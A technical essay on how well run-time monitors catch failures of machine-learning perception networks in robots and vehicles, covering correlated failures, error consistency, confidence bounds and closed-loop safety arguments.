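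Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only 127 or so such tests.

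Some shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Supporters of the technique criticised the study, and the researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the study's data also show that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were worse than some single programs.

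### What a network and its monitor share

A failure predictor for vision often has more in common with its primary network than the students' programs had with each other:

| Shared part | How both can fail |
|---|---|
| Camera | A dirty patch on the lens hides a distant pedestrian and looks like grey sky. |
| Training data | Neither model has seen a thin chain across a path. |
| Features | The detector's activations are the same with and without the pedestrian, so a predictor that reads them has nothing to detect. |
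| Labels | The laser used to label both models' training data measures the wall behind a glass door. |
| Task definition | The detector learned only about objects on the ground, and the failure labels ignore everything else, so both overlook a low branch. |

Shared software can have the same effect. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) models a self-driving system as a graph in which a fault in one function passes with some probability to each function that depends on it. Suppose a program that corrects lens distortion goes wrong on 0.1% of images. If the network fails on 90% of those images as a result, and the monitor misses half of those failures, undetected failures make up at least 0.045% of all images, however well the network and monitor perform on the rest.

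A predictor that shares a component with the primary network doesn't always fail on the same inputs. For example, when glare hides a pedestrian, a predictor that uses the same camera may still detect the glare.

### Measured overlap

The runway tests by Dario and colleagues show that the covariance can have either sign for the same primary network. This table compares their monitor of simple image properties with their monitor of the network's activations:

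| | Uncorrupted images | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network fails | 20% | 82% |
| Image-property monitor misses | 80% | 0% |
| Activation monitor misses | 80% | 94% |

In an equal mix of the two kinds of image, failures would go undetected on 8% of images with the image-property monitor and 47% with the activation monitor. Predictions from the average rates alone would be 20% and 44%. The image-property monitor has a negative covariance here because it rejects noisy images almost indiscriminately.

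Other studies measure how often two classifiers misclassify the same images. Their results apply to a monitor that runs a second classifier and raises an alarm when the two answers differ. Such a monitor misses a failure only if both classifiers give the same wrong answer, so the rate at which both are wrong is an upper limit on the rate of undetected failures.

The usual measure is *error consistency*,

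$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. The correction for chance is needed because two independent classifiers that are each right 95% of the time already match on 90.5% of images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that $\kappa$ is a rescaled covariance, so it can be converted into a joint error rate. For two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time:

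| Error consistency | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.15 | 0.96% |
| 0.45 | 2.4% |
| 0.78 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% |

*LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people. If these values held at a 5% error rate, even a human checker would share four to ten times as many errors with the model as expected by chance.

Errors overlap much more between two runs of the same model, so asking the same model again is a weak check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran vision-language models three times each on images where they had to follow coloured paths. Error consistency between runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and was 0.78 for GPT-5.4. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours in 42% to 74% of cases.

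Errors shared between different models may also be harder to expose by altering the image. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), researchers altered images that a model had misclassified. If at least three quarters of the models from other families had given the same wrong answer, the error persisted 61% of the time in one test domain and 19% in another. If at most a quarter had, it persisted 27% and 6% of the time. A monitor that alters the image and checks whether the answer changes may therefore be weakest on the errors that comparing answers with a second model would also miss. The comparison doesn't control for confidence, so the shared errors may have persisted because the models were more confident in them.

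Overlap is hard to measure when errors are rare, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) focuses on the uncertainty in such estimates. If two classifiers each misclassify 50 of 1,000 images and their errors are independent, they will share 2.5 errors on average, and five or more about one time in ten.

### When the primary network improves

Suppose the delivery robot's network fails on 50 of 1,000 images and the monitor misses 10 of those failures. Engineers retrain the network, which removes 30 failures that the monitor used to catch and adds five that it misses. The network now fails on only 25 images, half as many as before, but the monitor misses 15 of those failures, up from 10.

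Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli observed this effect in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning used a laser scanner to trigger emergency braking. They saved five versions of the network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios with varying routes and traffic. The network first drove without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

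The table compares the second and fifth versions, averaged over four levels of traffic:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Crashes the monitor failed to prevent | 26% | 42% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The fifth version was safer than the second without the monitor, but it crashed more often than the second when both had the monitor. Assuming that the monitor was still as effective as before would have led to a prediction of 0.107 crashes per km, an underestimate of 39%. The monitor made every version safer, and the fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can happen, since their simulated car was far less safe than any real product. The monitor also checked the car's actions rather than its perception.

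Popov and Strigini explain that an update is certain not to increase undetected failures only when it causes no failures on inputs that the old version handled correctly. Retraining a neural network rarely guarantees this. Vardal et al. (2024) describe an assurance process in which engineers recreate the monitors when they retrain the model. Terrosi and colleagues go further and call for testing the network and monitor together after every change.

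### Dependence that helps

A monitor is most useful where the primary network performs badly, so independence is not the ideal. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor had its two miss rates swapped, so that it missed 50% of failures in ordinary scenes and 5% in glare. Its miss rate averaged over scenes would rise from 9.5% to 45.5%, but undetected failures would fall from 1.05% to 0.55% of images. The covariance would be −0.77 percentage points.

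Even a monitor that flagged every glare image and nothing else would do slightly better than the original, missing failures on 0.9% of images. However, it would raise a false alarm on every glare image that the primary network handled correctly, which is 8% of all images.

Training on the primary network's failures encourages this helpful kind of dependence. In the example, a training set of 10,000 images contains 200 failures in glare and 90 in ordinary scenes, so a failure predictor can learn more about glare. The results for the surgical-video monitor of Pham and colleagues are consistent with this. Its miss rate was lowest under the strongest corruption, where failures are likely to be most common.

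Even when the covariance between broad scene types is negative, the monitor and the primary network can share failures within a type. A 5% miss rate in ordinary scenes may mean that the monitor misses one failure in 20 of every kind, or that it catches everything except chains. Both monitors could miss the same number of failures today, but a robot with the second would be much less safe in a town with many chains.

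### Ways to reduce shared failures

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, note that functional-safety standards require sufficient independence between a component and its monitor, and an analysis of common causes of failure. For redundant networks, they recommend different inputs, or different models, training data and development teams. These measures don't guarantee independence, so the covariance of the failures still has to be measured.

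Using a different sensor removes some physical causes of shared failure, such as a dirty camera lens. Littlewood and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee that design faults in the software processing each sensor's data will be independent. The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues supports this caution, since the monitor became less effective even though it used a laser that the driving network did not.

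A sensor is more useful when engineers can prove what it will detect. Bansal and colleagues build on a classical laser method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at least $kx+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the method misses none of these obstacles, so it doesn't matter how often the camera network does. The guarantee doesn't cover lower obstacles or whether an obstacle is correctly identified.

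There is less evidence that changing the architecture or training data helps. The students' programs shared faults despite their different designs, and members of a deep ensemble make many of the same mistakes even though they are trained separately. Besnier and colleagues improved a failure predictor by training it on artificially attacked images, but they measured how well it ranked errors, not whether its misses became less concentrated where the primary network was weakest.

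Image-only predictors don't use the primary network's features, but tests by Rahman and colleagues suggest that this can discard useful information. Combining them with predictors that use those features may help. On the uncorrupted runway images, 65% of the failures were missed by both the image-property monitor and the activation monitor, close to the 64% expected if their misses were independent. This is weak support for combining them, because the image-property monitor did little better than rejecting images at random, and random rejection would also miss failures independently of the activation monitor.

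Engineers can also aim for a negative covariance by making the monitor strongest where the network is weakest. Lowering the miss rate in a scene type prevents undetected failures in proportion to how common the scene type is multiplied by the network's failure rate there. For the delivery robot, cutting the miss rate in glare from 50% to 40% would prevent 20 undetected failures per 10,000 images, while eliminating all misses in ordinary scenes would prevent only 4.5. There is little evidence that deliberate diversity produces a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues cite one experiment with a negative correlation between programs, but they call the case "rather a contrived one", and the experimenters had planted the errors.

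*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers another approach, in which the second channel is so simple and thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it has no faults. They might be able to make that claim about a short program that checks laser distances, but not about a neural network trained to predict failures.

Training the primary network to avoid alarms could increase the covariance between its failures and the monitor's. The network would learn to avoid the failures that the monitor recognises, but would get no training signal from those the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using a monitor's alarms in training would further reduce the monitor's effectiveness.

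## Bounding undetected failures in a closed-loop safety argument

A robot with an imperfect perception network and an imperfect monitor can still be safe enough to use, but showing this takes an argument about the whole control loop. The argument has three premises:

1. The loop is safe as long as the perception error stays within a stated bound.
2. An alarm leads to a safe response in time.
3. Errors that exceed the bound without an alarm are rarer than a stated rate.

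If all three premises are true, perception errors make the robot unsafe no more often than that rate. Engineers can prove the first from the controller's code and a model of the robot's motion, but they have to measure the rate in the third.

### The bound on perception error

The bound is a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a set $R$ of safe states in which the controller is supposed to keep the robot. For each true state $x$, the contract $M(x)$ is a set of permitted perception outputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

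- **Conformance:** in every state in $R$, and in every environment within a stated range, the network's output lies in $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** in every state in $R$, any output in $M(x)$ leads to an action that keeps the robot in $R$.

A robot that starts in $R$ then stays there, because every step ends in a state from which the next step is also safe.

The delivery robot brakes when its distance estimate falls below 3 m. If it needs 1 m to stop, its contract could be that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 1 m. The robot then starts braking by the time an obstacle is 2 m away and stops with at least 1 m to spare. Unlike the robot's original 1 m tolerance, the contract doesn't limit underestimates. In the safety argument, a perception failure is any output that violates the contract.

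Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built such bounds for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They used regression on simulated images to find the centre of each set of permitted outputs, then made the set as large as safety allowed. A program checker confirmed that the controller was safe with any output in the set. They did not try to prove that the real network stayed within the bounds. In tests, over 90% of its outputs did so under some conditions, but the match was poor in some parts of the state space. (The term appears in the title of a 2023 paper by Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, which *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) cites.)

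The proof therefore establishes correctness but does not show that the network conforms to the contract. While the robot is running, a monitor has to estimate when the network has violated the contract.

### A safe response to every alarm

At 1.4 m/s, the delivery robot covers its one-metre margin in about 0.7 seconds. If the network overestimates the distance to a bollard, the monitor has to raise an alarm and the brakes have to engage within that time.

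The response must also be safe wherever the alarm occurs. Bansal and colleagues express this by requiring the robot to start in a set of states where it always has a verified safe action that leads to another state in the set. Stopping may be safe on a pavement but not halfway across a road.

The response also has to be safe when a false alarm triggers it. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an airliner that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

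### Multiplying two upper limits

Let $h$ be the share of frames on which the network violates the contract, and $\mu$ the share of those violations that the monitor misses. The share of frames with an undetected failure is then $h\mu$. $\mu$ must be the miss rate over the failures that occur in use, because averaging the miss rates of different scenes would ignore the covariance between failure rate and miss rate. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) calls the share that run-time measures catch, $1-\mu$, *diagnostic coverage*, a term from safety engineering, and argues that engineers must justify it separately for each class of error.

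Tests only give estimates of the two rates, so the argument needs an upper confidence limit for each. Suppose the monitor catches all of $n$ independent failures. With a true miss rate of $\mu$, the probability of this result is $(1-\mu)^n$. Setting that probability equal to the allowed chance of error $\delta$ gives the upper limit

$$\mu_U = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

If a monitor catches all 300 failures in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is $1-0.05^{1/300}$, or 0.99%. A monitor that missed 1% of failures would catch all 300 about 4.9% of the time. For $n$ failures, all caught, the limit at this confidence level is roughly $3/n$.

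| Independent failures tested | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The product of the two limits can be too low only if at least one of them is too low, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of error. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For 95% confidence in the product, engineers can therefore use 97.5% confidence for each limit.

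Suppose the delivery robot's network fails on 300 of 30,000 independent frames and the monitor catches every failure. At 97.5% confidence each, the failure rate is at most 1.12% and the miss rate at most 1.22%. Multiplying these gives a bound of 137 undetected failures per million frames. Using 99.5% confidence for the failure rate and 95.5% for the miss rate lowers the bound to 119 per million.

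Neither split gives a lower limit than counting undetected failures directly. With none in 30,000 frames, the direct limit is 100 per million at 95% confidence. Multiplying helps only if engineers can collect extra failures, for example by seeking out difficult scenes. If the monitor caught all of 3,000 failures, the product would fall to 14 per million, provided those failures occurred in the same proportions as in normal use or engineers reweighted them to match.

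When a model contains many estimated probabilities, each gets a smaller share of the allowed error. In one example, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides perception errors into 11 ranges and, in each state of the model, splits the allowed error equally among the ranges.

### From frames to hours

At 10 frames a second, a robot processes 36,000 frames an hour. One undetected failure per million frames would therefore average about one every 28 hours. A fleet of 100 robots, each driving eight hours a day, would have about 29 a day. With a failure-rate limit of 1.12%, the monitor would have to catch about 41,000 independent failures without a miss to support even this rate.

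Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can feasibly provide strong evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 uses. The target for failures that could destroy an airliner is far lower: one per billion flight hours. This target assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that together fly about 10 million hours, with ten systems that each have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. A slow delivery robot can have a less strict target because many of its undetected failures would harm nobody.

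The figure of 0.036 is correct even if failures cluster, but it counts frames rather than incidents. If each undetected failure lasts five seconds, it spans 50 frames, so incidents occur about once every 1,400 hours.

Clustering also weakens the evidence, because a monitor that catches a failure in one frame will probably catch it in the next. If 300 failed frames come from six incidents of 50 frames each, the monitor has passed closer to six tests than 300. The upper limit on the share of incidents it misses is then 39%.

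### Controllers that tolerate brief errors

Some undetected failures do not affect safety. The delivery robot moves 0.14 m between frames, so with a metre to spare, its perception can fail on seven frames in a row and the robot can still stop in time. Hsieh and colleagues note that a closed-loop system can tolerate occasional misclassifications. Burton's example requirement for a pedestrian detector similarly applies to any sequence of $N$ images rather than to each image.

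For such a controller, engineers have to bound the rate of long runs of undetected failures. That rate depends on how persistent the failures are. The table is based on an assumed rate of one undetected failure per million frames and a constant probability that a failure continues into the next frame.

| Chance of continuing | Average length | Incidents of eight or more frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 frames | one in 7,100 hours |
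| 90% | 10 frames | one in 580 hours |

The same failure rate per frame gives 12 times as many dangerous incidents when failures persist over more frames. A network that overlooks a thin chain may do so in every frame until the robot hits it. Engineers who treated frames as independent would miss this correlation and calculate that eight failures in a row almost never happen.

To tolerate brief errors, engineers also have to prove that the robot can still recover after seven wrong outputs, because the original contract does not cover the robot's position at that point.

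### An aircraft that checks its own vision

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a complete loop with a monitor for Boeing's experimental taxiing system. The system uses a network, TaxiNet, to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees from it.

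The analysis replaced the camera and the TaxiNet network with a table of probabilities. It divided distance into five ranges and heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to measure how often the network confused them. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, TaxiNet chose the correct range 67.5% of the time. A model checker combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and aircraft to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the permitted area.

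The monitor, called a run-time guard, is a failure predictor that uses rules about TaxiNet's activations, learned from 5,554 other images, to flag errors above 1 m or 5 degrees. After an alarm, the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of alarms in a row. The guard passed 82.1% of the images. TaxiNet chose the right heading range on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images, and the calculated chance of an unsafe state fell.

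In the published counts, the guard rejected only 34% of the images with a wrong heading range, along with 11% of those with the right one. The other 66% of wrong headings still reached the controller, so the safety gain came from making errors less common rather than eliminating them. The guard's rules target errors of a certain size, so they don't match these ranges exactly.

The calculated chance of aborting was very small, but the model treats each image as an independent draw. On that assumption, the probability of ten alarms in a row is about three in 100 million. If a smear on the lens caused the first alarm, however, it would probably cause the next nine too. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires independent test images and conditions that stay the same over time.

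They also calculated confidence intervals for the chance of an unsafe state, which was much harder than calculating a single value. The model checker handled 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds, but the interval software couldn't get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. Even then, they had to leave out confusions that never occurred in the data. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft turned one way led TaxiNet to report the opposite turn, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14%. In a smaller test, including such confusions barely changed the interval.

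*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the same taxiing system without using measured error probabilities. It assumes the worst case, in which TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

### Correcting perception while driving

Miao and colleagues' *runtime perception correction* reverses the contract by estimating, from the network's output, the set of true states that could have produced it. Rather than stopping the car when perception is doubtful, the method controls it as if it were in the most dangerous of those states. The car provably stays safe if the true state is always in the set and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

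The experiments used a simulated car that had to keep its lane and follow another vehicle. Three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All were safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, the nine in clear weather were safe and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure.

Correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe drives safe and lengthened those 33 by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, which violated the proof's main assumption. A Bayesian neural network trained on about 5,000 examples produced these sets, and on new data they contained the true state only 91.2% of the time.

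At that rate, even a short drive of 100 frames would contain about nine violations if they were spread evenly, so many of the 33 successful drives probably included violations that the car tolerated. The controller mattered too. Nine of the 12 unsafe drives used one controller, three used another and none used the third, although all three ran with the same perception networks, roads and weather.

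The correction does not signal when its set is wrong. These errors are the undetected failures in this design, and the safety argument would need to limit how often they occur and how long they last.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid measuring the miss rate by working instead with the probability $P_B$ that the monitor has any flaw. A monitor without flaws never misses a failure, and they conservatively assume that a flawed one misses every failure.

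This removes the problem of shared difficulty, because whether the monitor contains a flaw is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't depend on which input the robot meets. Given the main channel's failure rate $F_A$ and the probability $P_B$, a failure of the main channel is no evidence about the monitor. The two can therefore be multiplied:

$$\text{undetected failure rate}\le M+F_A P_B,$$

where $M$ is the rate of failures caused by parts that both channels share, such as a sensor.

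Suppose the delivery robot's network violates its contract once in 100 hours, the monitor has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and shared parts cause one undetected failure in a million hours. The bound is then about one undetected failure in 90,000 hours. Littlewood and Rushby consider 0.1% plausible for a very simple monitor with a formal proof. The 0.1% is the assessors' doubt about the design, not the share of failures that the monitor misses.

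Assessors' doubts about the two channels can also be linked. If the network fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so trust the monitor less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat this as a separate problem that the product formula does not solve.

A learned failure predictor hardly qualifies as possibly perfect. Any miss in testing proves that it is imperfect, which makes $P_B$ equal to 1 and the bound no better than it would be without a monitor. Catching all of 300 failures would avoid that result but would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 1%. To argue that the predictor is perfect, engineers would need a precise specification of when an image will cause a perception failure, and a proof that the predictor meets it.

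Even a perfectly written monitor may check the wrong thing. The monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a failed data bus. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the match between such a sign and the real event varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability. A failure predictor's score is also this kind of sign.

The classical laser detector that Bansal and colleagues use is a better candidate because it has a proven guarantee, which they use to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, a robot that needs to recognise a red light would still depend on its camera network.

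### When deployment differs from the tests

The measured limits, like PAC-Bayes and conformal guarantees, assume that the robot will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. Burton considers this problem unavoidable for complex systems such as self-driving cars, because nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs they will meet. Any measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate in use.

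As with conformal intervals, engineers can set a separate limit for each type of scene if they choose the types in advance. If undetected failures are rare enough in each of daylight, glare, rain and darkness, the robot is safe enough in any mix of them. With ten types of scene and 95% confidence overall, the monitor would have to catch all of 528 independent failures in each type of scene to support a miss rate of at most 1% in every one.

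Another option is to restrict the robot to the conditions tested, or to make it drive more slowly outside them. The robot then has to recognise when conditions have changed. A weather forecast can help it anticipate fog, but not a new kind of glass door.

Peper and colleagues propose testing whether the old model still fits in a new environment. They estimate an interval for each perception-error probability in the original environment, then use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safe operation that those intervals allow. Next, they collect labelled runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the same intervals. They might conclude, for example, that there is a 90% probability that the new environment fits the model and, if it does, at least a 95% chance that a run is safe. Wider intervals make a fit more likely but weaken the claim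 about safety.

The formal guarantee is for a conservative version that uses the state where the model fits worst. Peper and colleagues found this version too sensitive to states with little data, so they recommend the median state instead. The median fit could be good even if the model fitted badly in nearly half of the states, and those might be the states where a robot is most likely to fail.
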